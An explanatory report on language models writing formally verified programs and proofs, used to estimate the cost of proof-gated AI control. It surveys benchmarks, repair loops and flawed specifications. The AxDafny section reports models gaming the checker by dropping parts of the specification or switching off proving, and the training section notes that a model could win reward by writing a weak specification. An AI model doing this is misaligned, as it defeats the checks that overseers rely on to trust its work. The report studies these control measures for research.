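# What language models' verified code shows about the cost of requiring proofs

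## Verified code and the question it is used to test

Formal verification is the practice of proving that a computer program does what a precise written statement requires, using a mathematical proof that a machine can check. For most of its history, this was slow work for experts, and few programs were worth the effort. Large language models can now write both the program and the proof, and on small tasks they often succeed. Their progress has renewed interest in an older proposal for controlling AI systems, in which an AI may carry out an action only after it supplies a proof that the action is acceptable and a simple program checks that proof. The obvious worry is how much ability an AI would lose under this rule.

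An AI that must prove its actions acceptable before taking them can lose ability in two ways. It will have to forgo some acceptable actions because it can't find a proof for them. For the others, finding the proof will take computing time, and perhaps human help, that the action alone would not have needed. Programs are convenient for measuring both losses, since programmers have decades of experience with requiring proofs and can always write the same program without one.

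### An untrusted proposer and a small checker

The design behind the proposal has two parts, a proposer and a checker. The proposer searches for an action and a proof that the action meets a stated condition. The checker is a short program that goes through the proof step by step and allows the action only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Safety then depends on the checker and the stated condition, so nobody has to understand what the proposer is doing, however clever, opaque or unreliable it is.

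All this depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. *Provably safe systems* (2023) relies on that difference to argue that people can control very powerful AI. In its proposal, the AI finds the proof, and people need to understand only the condition being proved and a verifier of perhaps a few hundred lines.

The idea comes from operating systems. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, showed how the kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, could accept a program from an untrusted source if the program came with a proof that it obeyed the kernel's published safety policy. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, worked out the details. The recipient publishes rules, for instance about which memory locations a program may read. The supplier compiles the program and attaches a proof that it follows those rules. The recipient checks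 the proof once and can then run the code repeatedly without further checks. If someone tampers with the code or the proof on the way, either the proof is no longer valid and the recipient rejects the package, or the program still obeys the policy.

Necula's results showed both a benefit of requiring proofs and a difficulty in producing them. One experiment concerned packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application wants to see. Kernels of the time kept such filters safe by accepting them only in a restricted language and interpreting them instruction by instruction. Necula's hand-written filters, each with its proof, ran ten times as fast. The proof requirement made this speed possible, because without a proof the kernel would have accepted only the slower, interpreted filters. A very simple theorem prover was enough to produce proofs for the small examples,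 but Necula thought the method unlikely to scale to programs of realistic size. Checking proofs already took little computation in 1997, but the design lacked a proposer strong enough to supply them for larger programs.

Researchers on AI safety arrived at a similar design from a different problem, that of an AI which rewrites itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled agents that approve the construction of successors much like themselves, and met an obstacle from mathematical logic: an agent that acts only on proofs has great difficulty proving that a successor using the same proof system deserves its trust. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, gave the design behind such agents an explicit form. After an observation *o*, a component called the suggester offers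 an action *a* together with a proof of the inequality

EU(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU(*o*, *f*(*o*)).

EU is expected utility, the average value of the outcome by the agent's own measure. The agent does *a* if the proof is valid, and takes the fallback action *f*(*o*) if the proof is faulty or missing. The fallback can be as simple as doing nothing.

So long as the proof system proves only true statements, such an agent never does worse, in expectation, than its fallback. How much better it does depends on what the suggester manages to prove. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, points out that only some of the safe policies are provably safe, and the ability a proof requirement costs lies in the gap between the two. (Later work on self-modifying agents has partly left proofs behind: Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study agents that maximise expected utility,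 for which the logical obstacle is less of a barrier.)

Theory also guarantees that, in full generality, the gap is never empty. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider any gate that always reaches a verdict, accept or reject, on each proposed update to an AI. They construct an update that obtains the gate's verdict on itself, then behaves well if the gate rejects it and badly if the gate accepts it. Either verdict is wrong, so no such gate can reject every bad update and accept every good one. A search for proofs that stops when its budget runs out, followed by a check, is a gate of this kind. If its logic is sound, it accepts no bad updates, so it must reject at least one good one.

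That result, however, concerns an update designed to defeat the gate, and little of what people want from an AI is like that. Moser and colleagues also show that the conflict disappears when the score depends only on a run of bounded length and the list of proposals is finite. The result does not establish how often a proof requirement gets in the way of ordinary work, so that has to be measured.

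The measurement matters more now that researchers are building proof-gated agents, AI agents that carry out an action only if a checker has accepted a proof that the action meets a stated condition. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies this rule to every payment, booking or message an agent sends. If a proof is rejected, the agent may repair it or choose a different action. In the paper's running example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip under a contract that caps spending at 2,000 euros and allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent first tries to book the agency's partner hotel, which has no rating. The statement it would have to prove is false, so the checker accepts no proof and the booking is not made. The agent then obtains a rating of 8 for another hotel and books it for 900 euros, with a proof.

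*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes the same division of labour. A language model proposes actions, and a small runtime, audited in the proof assistant Lean, makes the final decision on each one. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying programs attach a proof to each modification, and gives recent progress in verification and language models as the reason to reconsider the idea. For all such systems, it is uncertain whether people can describe acceptable actions in the world as exactly as they describe acceptable programs.

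### What there is to prove: the largest element of a list

Take a function that receives a list of whole numbers, with at least one entry, and returns the largest. A *specification* is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must do or must never do. For this function it consists of two conditions on the result:

1. the result is in the list;
2. no element of the list exceeds the result.

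Both conditions are necessary. A function that always returns the first entry satisfies condition 1 but can fail condition 2. A function that adds up the absolute values of all the entries and then adds one satisfies condition 2 but fails condition 1. Together, the conditions determine the answer but leave open how the program finds it. The caller must also supply a list with at least one entry. This kind of requirement is called a precondition, and the conditions on the result are called postconditions.

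The *implementation* is the program itself. The natural one walks along the list and remembers the largest entry so far. In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, it looks like this:

```
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures m in xs
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |xs| ==> xs[i] <= m
{
  m := xs[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |xs|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |xs|
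    invariant m in xs
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> xs[i] <= m
  {
    if xs[k] > m { m := xs[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the two `ensures` lines are conditions 1 and 2. The rest is ordinary code, apart from the three lines that begin with `invariant`.

Those three lines contain most of the *proof*. Testing the function on a thousand lists shows only how it behaves on those lists, whereas a proof has to cover every possible list. Because the loop runs a different number of times for each list length, the proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that *m* is an entry of the list and none of the first *k* entries exceeds it.

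Three short arguments then suffice, and none of them requires running the program. Before the first pass, *m* is the first entry and *k* is 1, so the invariant holds. If it holds before a pass, it also holds afterward, because the code compares *m* with the next entry and keeps the larger of the two. When the loop stops, *k* equals the length of the list, so "none of the first *k* entries" means no entry in the list, which is condition 2.

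A *proof checker* is a program that accepts or rejects a proof that code matches its specification, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Fedorin (2026) stresses in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that even when the proof is accepted, the specification may not be the one its author wanted.

### Who does the proving in Dafny, Verus, Lean and Rocq

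Most of the evidence on AI-written proofs of programs comes from four systems that divide the proof work differently. This split is old. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a researcher who works on verified compilers, traces one tradition to Automath in 1967 and another to the Davis–Putnam algorithm of 1960. In the first, a person writes a proof in a formal language and a small program checks it. In the second, the machine tries to settle mathematical statements, or at least restricted classes of them, without guidance.

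Dafny and Verus are *automated verifiers* that draw on the second tradition. Verus works on programs in Rust, a language popular for operating systems and other low-level software. The author supplies the program, the specification and annotations such as the invariants above. The verifier turns these into logical formulas that, if true, guarantee the program meets its specification, much as Necula's system did for machine code. It then passes the formulas to a solver.

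A solver looks for a counterexample. For the second of the three arguments above, it searches for a list, a value of *m* and a value of *k* for which the invariant holds before a pass and fails after it. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the formula is true and that part of the proof is finished. For the function above, the three invariants should be enough. On harder programs the solver may stop without an answer or run out of time, and the author then has to strengthen an invariant or state an intermediate fact. Often the program is correct when this happens, and the annotations leave out something the solver needs.

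Lean and Rocq are *proof assistants*, in which the author writes the proof and a small core program, the kernel, checks it. Rocq is the new name of Coq, and older papers use the old name. Rocq Prover's *All Releases* lists the change as complete with version 9. An author in Lean would probably write the largest-element function recursively, state conditions 1 and 2 as a theorem about it, and prove the theorem by induction, showing that it holds for a list with one entry and that, if it holds for some list, it still holds after one more entry is added to the front. The author enters the proof as a series of commands, called tactics, each of which reduces what remains to be shown. Some tactics handle routine arithmetic or a finite set of cases automatically, so the difference from Dafny is one of degree.

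The tools also differ in what a user has to trust. Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that Lean is a big piece of software but that believing a result requires trusting only its kernel. He also said that users can export a proof and verify it with other, independent checkers. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), which describes AI agents that write proofs in Rocq, likewise relies only on the Rocq kernel for a proof's validity. Users of Dafny or Verus normally have to trust more code. The translator that produces formulas and the solver are both large programs, and a bug in either could let a false claim through.

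In Dafny or Verus, a language model must find the right invariants and hints but can leave the routine reasoning to the solver, whereas in Lean or Rocq it must usually write the proof itself. A model's score in one system is therefore a poor predictor of its score in another, even for the same function.

### Why programs make a fair test, and what counts as cost

Verified programming resembles the proof-gated agent in the respects that matter most for the cost of requiring proofs. The proposer is a strong search process, since a language model can write a proof, see why the checker rejected it, and try again many times. The checker is strict, and a fluent explanation does not help a proof pass. Researchers can also give the same model the same task without asking for a proof and compare the results, which provides a cleaner baseline than most proposals for making AI safer have.

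In this report, *proof overhead* means the additional failures, computation, time and human work involved in getting verified rather than unverified code for the same task. The failures are tasks for which the model can write a working program but cannot get a proof accepted. Computation includes both the model's own and the solver's or kernel's, and time is measured until an accepted result arrives. Human work includes writing the specification, giving a hint when a proof is stuck, and reading the result to see what it establishes.

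Reducing one of these components can increase another. A model that gets more attempts will fail on fewer tasks but use more computation. A hint from an expert may reduce both failures and computation but take an afternoon of the expert's time. A low figure for one component is therefore hard to interpret without the others.

Requiring proofs can also slow the program itself. Necula noted that a supplier may alter code to make it easier to prove, for example by adding a run-time check that an array index stays within bounds. The check simplifies the proof but takes a little time to run. A fair comparison therefore has to consider the code the model delivered as well as the effort of proving it.

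## How a language model writes a program together with its proof

Language models rarely write a correct proof on the first try. In *VeruSAGE-Bench*, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) asked several models to prove functions from eight real software systems written in Verus. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the stronger models in the comparison, got the proof right on the first attempt for only 3% of the tasks, but it eventually proved most of them by repeatedly running the verifier, reading the errors and changing the proof.

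Most systems that write verified code are built around a generate-check-repair loop. Given a specification, the model writes a program meant to meet it, adds annotations or a proof, and runs the checker. If the checker rejects the result, the model uses the error messages to revise the program or the proof. The loop ends when the checker accepts the result or the system reaches its limit on attempts, time or money.

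### What the model has to invent

In most experiments a person has already written the specification and the model only has to read it, though it can be long. Yang and colleagues' tasks contain 498 lines of specification on average, and those from the hardest project, which manages clusters of servers, contain about 2,000.

A model that writes the specification must also decide whatever the request leaves open. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had AI agents write specifications in Lean from short English descriptions and compared them with reference versions written by people. When the two versions differed but both were reasonable readings of the description, about half of the differences concerned the edges of the permitted input, such as an empty list or a negative number.

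*VeriStruct* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that writes specifications for existing Rust code. The system receives the code and some unit tests, which are short programs that use the code and check the results. Verus must then prove from the specifications that every test succeeds, so a specification that is too weak fails. For a data structure, the model also needs a simple mathematical description of what the memory contains. A ring buffer, for example, is a fixed block of memory that a program fills in a circle, with two markers for where the contents begin and end. The useful description is the sequence of stored items in order, because adding an item extends the sequence. The model sometimes copied the memory and the two markers instead, which would have filled every later specification with arithmetic about positions. VeriStruct therefore prompts the model a second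 time for a simpler description.

A model has more freedom in writing the program, because any program that meets the specification is acceptable. It can therefore choose one that is easy to prove correct but slow. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) translated programming-contest problems into Dafny and ran the verified solutions on the contests' original tests. The specifications required correct answers but did not limit running time. More than half of the verified solutions to the easy problems failed, all because they exceeded the time or memory limit.

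The proof usually takes the most invention. Besides loop invariants, the model may need a termination argument, which shows that a loop eventually stops by identifying a quantity that shrinks on every pass. It may add assertions, which are facts for the verifier to prove at one point and use afterwards, and it may need lemmas, which are auxiliary statements with their own proofs. Small textbook programs mostly need loop invariants, but real systems depend much more on lemmas. In Yang and colleagues' tasks, the human proofs used 2.6 lemmas on average, and there was less than one loop for every ten tasks.

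### A rejected proof and its repair in Dafny

Suppose a model has to write the function that returns the largest element of a list. It sets *m* to the first entry and *k* to 1, as in the finished version shown earlier, and continues with this loop:

```
  while k < |xs|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |xs|
    invariant m in xs
  {
    if xs[k] > m { m := xs[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
```

The program is correct, but Dafny rejects it. Dafny could not prove at the end of the method that no element exceeds *m*, which is the second postcondition.

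The reason is that Dafny, when checking the code after a loop, assumes only that the invariants hold and that the loop condition `k < |xs|` is false. For the list [3, 7], this allows a state in which *m* is 3 and *k* is 2. The number 3 is in the list, *k* is within its bounds and the loop has stopped, but 7 is greater than 3. The program never reaches this state, but the annotations don't rule it out.

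To repair the proof, the model has to find a statement that is true on every pass and strong enough at the end. Copying the postcondition into the loop does not work. "No entry of the list exceeds *m*" is false before the first pass for [3, 7], and Dafny would reject it as an invariant. The model has to restrict the claim to the entries that the loop has already examined:

```
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> xs[i] <= m
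```

With this line added, the proof should go through.

Now suppose the model had also reversed the comparison and written `xs[k] < m`, so that the program returns the smallest element. With only the two original invariants, Dafny would report the same error, that it could not prove the second postcondition. The error would change only after the model added the missing invariant. Dafny would then fail to prove that a pass through the loop preserves that invariant, and a run on [3, 7], which returns 3, would confirm that the program is wrong. From the first error alone, a model cannot tell whether to fix the program or the proof.

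Breen and colleagues' AxDafny is a typical implementation of the loop. A model called the proposer receives the Dafny file and returns a complete version with code and annotations. Models sometimes get a proof accepted by dropping part of the specification or using a command that switches off proving, so simple text checks reject any version that does either. Dafny then tries to verify the file and returns each error with its location and, optionally, a counterexample like the one above. A second model looks for subtler ways around the specification. After every round, a model rewrites a set of notes on earlier attempts. The proposer receives these notes and its full previous attempt when it tries again. The system stops after 20 attempts.

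### The same function in Lean

A Lean version of the function, with its theorem and the proof written out, can look like this:

```
def largest (x : Int) : List Int → Int
  | [] => x
  | y :: ys => max x (largest y ys)

theorem largest_correct (x : Int) (xs : List Int) :
    largest x xs ∈ x :: xs ∧ ∀ a ∈ x :: xs, a ≤ largest x xs := by
  induction xs generalizing x with
  | nil => simp [largest, Int.le_refl]
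  | cons y ys ih =>
    have ⟨isEntry, isBound⟩ := ih y
    have step : largest x (y :: ys) = max x (largest y ys) := rfl
    constructor
    · by_cases h : x ≤ largest y ys
      · have e : largest x (y :: ys) = largest y ys := by omega
        rw [e]
        exact List.mem_cons_of_mem x isEntry
      · have e : largest x (y :: ys) = x := by omega
        rw [e]
        simp
    · intro a ha
      cases ha with
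      | head => omega
      | tail _ ha =>
        have := isBound a ha
        omega
```

The function takes the list's first entry *x* and the remaining entries *xs* as separate arguments, so the list is never empty and the precondition is unnecessary. `x :: xs` means the list that starts with *x* and continues with *xs*. The theorem states the two conditions from the specification, joined by "and".

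The proof is by induction on the rest of the list. If the rest is empty, the only entry is *x*, and the tactic `simp`, which simplifies a statement using known facts, proves this case. Otherwise the rest begins with some *y*, and the induction hypothesis `ih` gives both conditions for the list that starts at *y*. The model then has to prove each condition for the longer list. For the first, it considers two cases. The result is the largest element of the rest if that element is at least *x*, and *x* otherwise. For the second, it considers whether an entry *a* is *x* or an element of the rest. The tactic `omega` handles the whole-number arithmetic, but the model has to choose the cases and cite the facts that connect them.

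The words `generalizing x` are easy to overlook. Without them, the induction hypothesis is about a list that still begins with *x*, while the proof needs one about a list that begins with *y*. The theorem is true, but the proof gets stuck because the assumption carried from one step to the next is too weak, much as in the first Dafny attempt.

Lean can show what remains to be proved after each tactic, and this information helps models. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, published by the formal methods company Galois, is an engineer's account of using the coding agent Claude Code in 2025 to put a research paper on concurrent programs into Lean. The agent first stated each theorem with the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof, and later worked on the proof by building the project, reading the errors and correcting them. Midway through, the engineer installed a tool that let the agent inspect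 the remaining goals, search the code and try short snippets, and the agent became noticeably better at proving theorems.

### Repair or a fresh start

A system can use its compute to repair one attempt or to start again many times. Repair uses the checker's output. Fresh attempts can run in parallel, and a misunderstanding in one does not carry over to the others.

Whether repairing a failed attempt works better than making a fresh one seems to depend on the model. In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 77 textbook algorithms with matching specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The success rate of Google's Gemini-3 Flash in Dafny nearly tripled over 15 rounds of repair. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, stopped improving after three or four rounds. When Zhao and colleagues held its total number of generations fixed, repair was no better than fresh attempts,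 and long chains of repair were often worse. They suspect that the weaker model gained little from the error messages and was in effect trying again from scratch.

The number of repair rounds that help also depends on the task. Breen and colleagues tested AxDafny on existing programs stripped of their invariants and assertions, and most of the gains came within the first five rounds. Further rounds kept helping when the system had to write the whole program as well. VeriStruct combines sampling with repair. It generates three versions at each step, keeps the one with the most verified functions, and then allows up to five rounds of repair.

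### Whole proofs or lemma by lemma

For small functions, a model can write the whole proof at once and then correct it. Larger proofs usually need lemmas. *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short function that checks whether a list is in ascending order with no value appearing more than twice. Its human-written proof uses 17 lemmas, some of which depend on others. One states that a value's count in two joined lists is the sum of its counts in each.

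Dividing a proof this way keeps errors local, and the model can check the main argument before it has proved every lemma. But the model has to guess which lemmas will be provable and useful. Earlier benchmarks often removed this difficulty by supplying the lemma statements. Yang and colleagues ran their tasks with and without these statements. Without them, even Claude Opus 4.5, their strongest model, succeeded less often and needed much more time.

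Silva and colleagues removed lemmas from existing Verus projects step by step. Generally, the more they removed, the less often the agents succeeded and the more each attempt cost. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol succeeded, it seldom reconstructed the human proof. Of 200 solved tasks with missing lemmas, it wrote no new lemmas in 32%, entirely different ones in 53%, and at least one of the originals in only 15%. Requiring an agent to prove an original lemma exactly as stated can even make the task harder if a simpler lemma would do. Memorised proofs therefore probably don't explain most of the successes. The results also suggest that the number of lemmas in a human proof is only a rough guide to how hard the task is for a model.

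### General agents, specialised systems and training

Early systems gave the model a fixed procedure. AutoVerus, from 2024, imitated the way an expert works, with separate prompts for drafting the proof, refining it, and debugging it using the verifier's errors. VeriStruct follows this approach and adds prompts for specifications and data structures. It chooses a repair prompt by matching each error message against a list of patterns. For instance, Verus does not allow a specification to call an ordinary Rust function. If one does, the repair prompt includes this rule and a request for a version of the function that specifications may use.

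Yang and colleagues built a larger system of this kind on top of AutoVerus. According to *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026), one component analyses the error, another selects one of 35 repair actions, and a language model then writes the change from a specialised prompt. Yang and colleagues compared the system with general coding agents that had access to Verus and one paragraph of instructions, which *ExVerus* (2026) reprints. The instructions were to keep editing the proof until Verus reported no errors, and to leave the program and its specification alone.

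The custom system's fixed procedure helped weaker models but held back stronger ones. It raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 17% to 41%, but with Sonnet 4.5 the custom system reached 67% and the general agent 81%. Part of that gap may come from the custom system's limit of 20 steps or 20 minutes, since the general agent had no such limit. A structured procedure can still help when the model also has to write the specifications. VeriStruct, using the older model o1, verified 128 of 129 functions, while Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 verified 102, though the functions came from only eleven small modules.

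Another option is a model trained specifically to write proofs. In a preliminary comparison on 32 Lean tasks, Sosso and colleagues found that Claude Code with Lean tools proved 31, while Kimina-Prover, one of these specialised models, proved 7. Kimina-Prover was at a disadvantage because it had only one attempt and did not receive the checker's errors. Aristotle, a specialised system that combines a model with a search through partial proofs, proved 28. Access to feedback may explain more of the difference than whether the model is general or specialised.

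Proof checkers are also useful for training models, which have seen few verified programs. *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (2024) counted fewer than 500 verified Verus files on GitHub. Its method is to have a model generate proofs, keep those that Verus accepts, train the model on them and repeat. Reinforcement learning uses the checker's result more directly, by rewarding the model when its output is accepted. Zhao and colleagues cite Re:Form, a project that trains models to write Dafny in this way, and Sun and colleagues suggest the same for Verus. This allows any number of attempts to be checked without human graders. But the reward depends only on meeting the specification, so a model that also writes the specification could get the reward by writing one that requires very little.

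### When no proof arrives

Some failures happen before proving begins. Zhao and colleagues tracked Gemini-3 Flash's errors through the rounds of repair. In Dafny, syntax and type errors mostly disappeared after the first few rounds, and the remaining errors were conditions the verifier could not prove. In Verus, syntax and type errors persisted to the end, probably because the model had to follow both Rust's rules and Verus's. In Lean, the model often cited nonexistent lemmas, and it also misapplied real ones.

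The solver in Dafny or Verus can fail to verify a correct program when the proof depends on a fact about every entry of a list. The solver has to choose which entries to apply the fact to. If it tries too few, it misses connections the proof needs, and if it tries too many, it runs out of time. A language model can often help by adding an assertion about the relevant entry or by moving the difficult step into a lemma. But models are poor at judging which hints the solver needs. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5's successful proofs added a median of 24 lines, compared with 9 for the human versions, and 16 of the lines in one short proof were unnecessary.

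Weak invariants become much harder to fix in large systems. Suppose a group of servers must never have two leaders at once. To prove that every step preserves this property, the model may also need to prove that no server votes twice in the same election. It then has to prove a stronger statement than the specification requires, which can seem counterintuitive when it has just failed to prove the weaker one. Yang and colleagues identify this problem as a major reason for failure in their hardest project. Silva and colleagues found it in a proof about Raft, a protocol that keeps a group of servers in agreement. Across a wide range of difficulty levels, the cheaper model GPT-6 Luna either solved the task or proved all the lemmas it had to supply except the same three of this kind.

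An agent can also keep making repairs without getting closer to a proof. The Galois engineer often saw Claude Code repeatedly try the same few fixes, especially after a change to a basic definition that affected much of the project. Rare conceptual mistakes that caused no error did more harm. The agent wrote its misunderstanding into comments and later relied on them. Stopping early is no better. On the hardest project, o4-mini ran Verus only 2.6 times per task before it stopped, while Sonnet 4.5 ran it 13.6 times. At the other extreme, Opus 4.5 spent more than $500 on a single task and ended by explaining that the solver could not connect the facts.

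A failed search for a proof does not show whether one exists. Every task in the benchmark of Silva and colleagues comes from a project with a complete proof, so each failure there means that the agent did not find one. When GPT-6 Sol failed, it had nearly always reached the limit of $5 per attempt, so a larger budget might have turned some failures into successes. GPT-6 Luna never reached the limit, so its failures must have had another cause. In ordinary use, the program may be wrong, the specification may be impossible to meet, or the model may have missed a proof. A proof-gated agent would take its fallback action in all three cases.

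Several methods help to tell these cases apart. Testing can expose a wrong program, and a prover can try to prove the statement false, as Aristotle does. Sosso and colleagues asked their agents to distinguish failing to find a proof from believing the task was impossible, and to support any claim of impossibility with an argument. When the Claude agent tried to prove programs against the benchmark's reference specifications, it reported 48 tasks as impossible and blamed the specification for 42 of them. Occasionally the program was at fault. One program searched for a root of a polynomial in at most 200 steps, which is too few for some inputs the specification covers.

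Two of the benchmark's tasks depended on open mathematical questions. One was to write a program that applies the Collatz rule repeatedly until it reaches 1. The rule halves an even number and replaces an odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1. The program is a few lines long and works on every number anyone has tried, but proving it correct for all numbers would essentially require proving the Collatz conjecture.

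## Reading the reported success rates

The success rate of a model that writes verified code is the share of tasks on which the proof checker accepts its output, within a stated budget and number of attempts. Published rates range from under 1% to 100%, sometimes on the same tasks. The rate depends on what the model received, what it had to produce, how often it could try and whether every task had a solution. Without knowing these, a reader can't safely conclude from a low rate that an AI would lose most of its ability if it had to prove its work, or from a high rate that it would lose almost none.

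### What the models received and had to produce

The least demanding tasks start from a finished program. DafnyBench, from 2024, is a set of 782 Dafny programs with their invariants and assertions removed. The model has to put back enough of them for Dafny to verify the program.

Other benchmarks supply a specification but no program, so the model must write both the program and the proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, call this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model writes unverified code from a loose description. They collected 12,504 specifications from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical software, and used a language model to translate many of them between Dafny, Verus and Lean. Two harder sets also supply a specification without a program, but add a description in English. AlgoVeri,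 by Zhao and colleagues, contains 77 textbook algorithms, and LCB-Pro-Dafny contains 250 contest problems that Breen and colleagues translated to test AxDafny.

Three benchmarks also test whether models can write specifications. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses 189 small problems in Lean to test programs, specifications and proofs separately and then together. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) does the same in Verus with 1,006 problems from the programming practice and contest websites LeetCode and Codeforces. CLEVER, with 161 short problems in Lean, is stricter. The model must write a specification from an English description, then prove it equivalent to a reference version that it did not see while writing. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference.

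The table gives results from the first evaluations. The results from 2024 and 2025 are historical, because the models that produced them, such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, are now several generations old.

| Benchmark | Model receives | Model writes | Tasks | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench (2024) | specification, program | annotations | 782 | repeated, with errors shown | 68% |
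| Vericoding benchmark (2025) | specification | program, proof | 2,334 Dafny, 2,166 Verus, 2,361 Lean | 5 on most tasks, with errors shown | best single model: 67.5% Dafny, 30.9% Verus, 17.9% Lean |
| VERINA, proofs only (2025) | description, specification, program | proof | 189 | 1 | 4.9% (o3) |
| VERINA, end to end (2025) | description | specification, program, proof | 189 | 1 | 3.2% (o3 and o4-mini) |
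| CLEVER (2025) | description | specification, program, two proofs | 161 | 600 seconds | 0.6% (one task) |
| AlgoVeri (2026) | description, specification | program, proof | 77 in each language | 15 rounds of repair | Gemini-3 Flash: 40.3% Dafny, 24.7% Verus, 7.8% Lean |
| VeriContest, proofs only (2026) | specification, program | proof | 1,006 | 1 | 13.8% (GPT-5.5) |
| VeriContest, end to end (2026) | description | specification, program, proof | 1,006 | 1 | 6.8% (GPT-5.5) |
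| LCB-Pro-Dafny (2026) | description, specification | program, proof | 250 | 1, or up to 20 with errors shown | 11.6% (GPT-5.5), 56.4% (AxDafny) |

### How many tries, and with what help

In most of these evaluations, the models succeeded much more often at writing ordinary code than at writing proofs. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the ten models that Xie and colleagues tested, wrote a program that passed every test for 97.5% of the VeriContest problems. It wrote a correct specification for 57.2%. When given both the program and the specification, it wrote a proof that Verus accepted for 13.8%. Multiplying the three rates gives 7.7%, close to the 6.8% it achieved end to end, and most of the loss comes from the proofs. The pattern was the same for o3 on VERINA in 2025, with success rates of 72.6% for programs, 52.3% for specifications and 4.9% for proofs.

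Some of the difficulty lies in writing the program, before the proof. GPT-5.5 wrote working programs 97.5% of the time from the English description, 77.4% from the formal specification, and 84.5% from both. A common mistake was to copy types that exist only in Verus specifications into code that has to run, so unfamiliar notation probably explains part of the drop. On VERINA, however, Ye and colleagues found that adding the specification to the description helped models write correct programs.

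The proof rates above are for a single attempt at each problem, without feedback from the checker. Xie and colleagues separated the effect of extra attempts from that of feedback on a sample of 200 VeriContest problems. GPT-5.5 proved 10.5% with one attempt and 20.5% with ten independent attempts. It proved 48.5% with ten rounds of repair, in which it saw its previous proof and Verus's error messages. The highest rate is almost five times the lowest, and most of the difference comes from feedback.

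Breen and colleagues found a similar gap on DafnyBench. GPT-5.5 verified 54.6% of the programs in one attempt and 88.9% inside AxDafny, which allows up to 20 attempts. Older models gained fewer percentage points. On VERINA in 2025, up to 64 rounds of repair raised the proof rate to at most 20.1%.

A proof-gated agent can read a rejection and try again, so the success rates with repair are the relevant ones. Using a one-attempt rate would overstate how many acceptable actions the agent would have to give up, though that rate gives some indication of how much work the others would take.

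An "attempt" can mean different things in different studies. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated the VeriContest programs and specifications into Lean and had agents prove them. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check. But between official checks, the agents could run Lean on scratch copies as often as they liked, so a proof that passed its first official check might already have failed many times. Serbanuta and colleagues warn against comparing the 71% figure with one-attempt rates.

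Combining models raises the rate too. Bursuc and colleagues report headline rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. No single model came close to these rates (the table gives the single-model figures). The combined rates fairly describe what someone could have achieved in 2025 by running all nine models, because the checker makes it safe to keep whichever answer passes. But reaching them took up to 45 attempts on most tasks.

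A success rate can count whole programs or individual lemmas. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that Aria, an agent that rebuilt the proofs in three existing Rocq projects, proved between 73% and 79% of the lemmas at the first attempt and needed less than one retry per lemma on average. These rates are far higher than the one-attempt rates above, but a program's proof may need many lemmas. If a proof has ten lemmas, each with an independent 75% chance of passing at the first attempt, all ten would pass only about 6% of the time.

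### Tasks with faulty specifications

A model can fail because the problem is impossible to solve. Sosso and colleagues audited CLEVER and found faults in the reference specifications of 80 of its 161 problems. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. Another four problems were infeasible for other reasons, and in 13 the English description allowed a sensible reading that differed from the reference, so a model could write a good specification and still fail.

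Many of the faults were mistakes in writing Lean. In 15 problems, the reference used "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For the function that returns the largest element of a list, this mistake might turn condition 2 into the claim that every number *i* is a position in the list and the entry at *i* is at most *m*. No list has a position for every number, so no program could meet this specification.

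The audit shows how much a success rate depends on which problems and specifications are counted. Under CLEVER's own rules, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 completed 59 of the 161 problems, or 37%. All 59 were among the 78 problems with a sound reference and no other defect, so its success rate on those was 76%. Sosso and colleagues then let the agent prove its programs against its own specifications and accepted any specification that was a defensible reading of the description. On the 157 problems where this was feasible, the agent succeeded on 151, or 96%, in at least one of two runs. The 96% figure depends on the agent's own judgment of which specifications were defensible, although the auditors inspected its reasoning. In the original 2025 evaluation, older models with a ten-minute limit completed one of the 161 problems.

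Faults can also inflate a success rate. Claude Code proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed references, and it succeeded more often when the flaw weakened the specification. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations. Those proofs are valid, but they prove something other than what the benchmark's creators intended.

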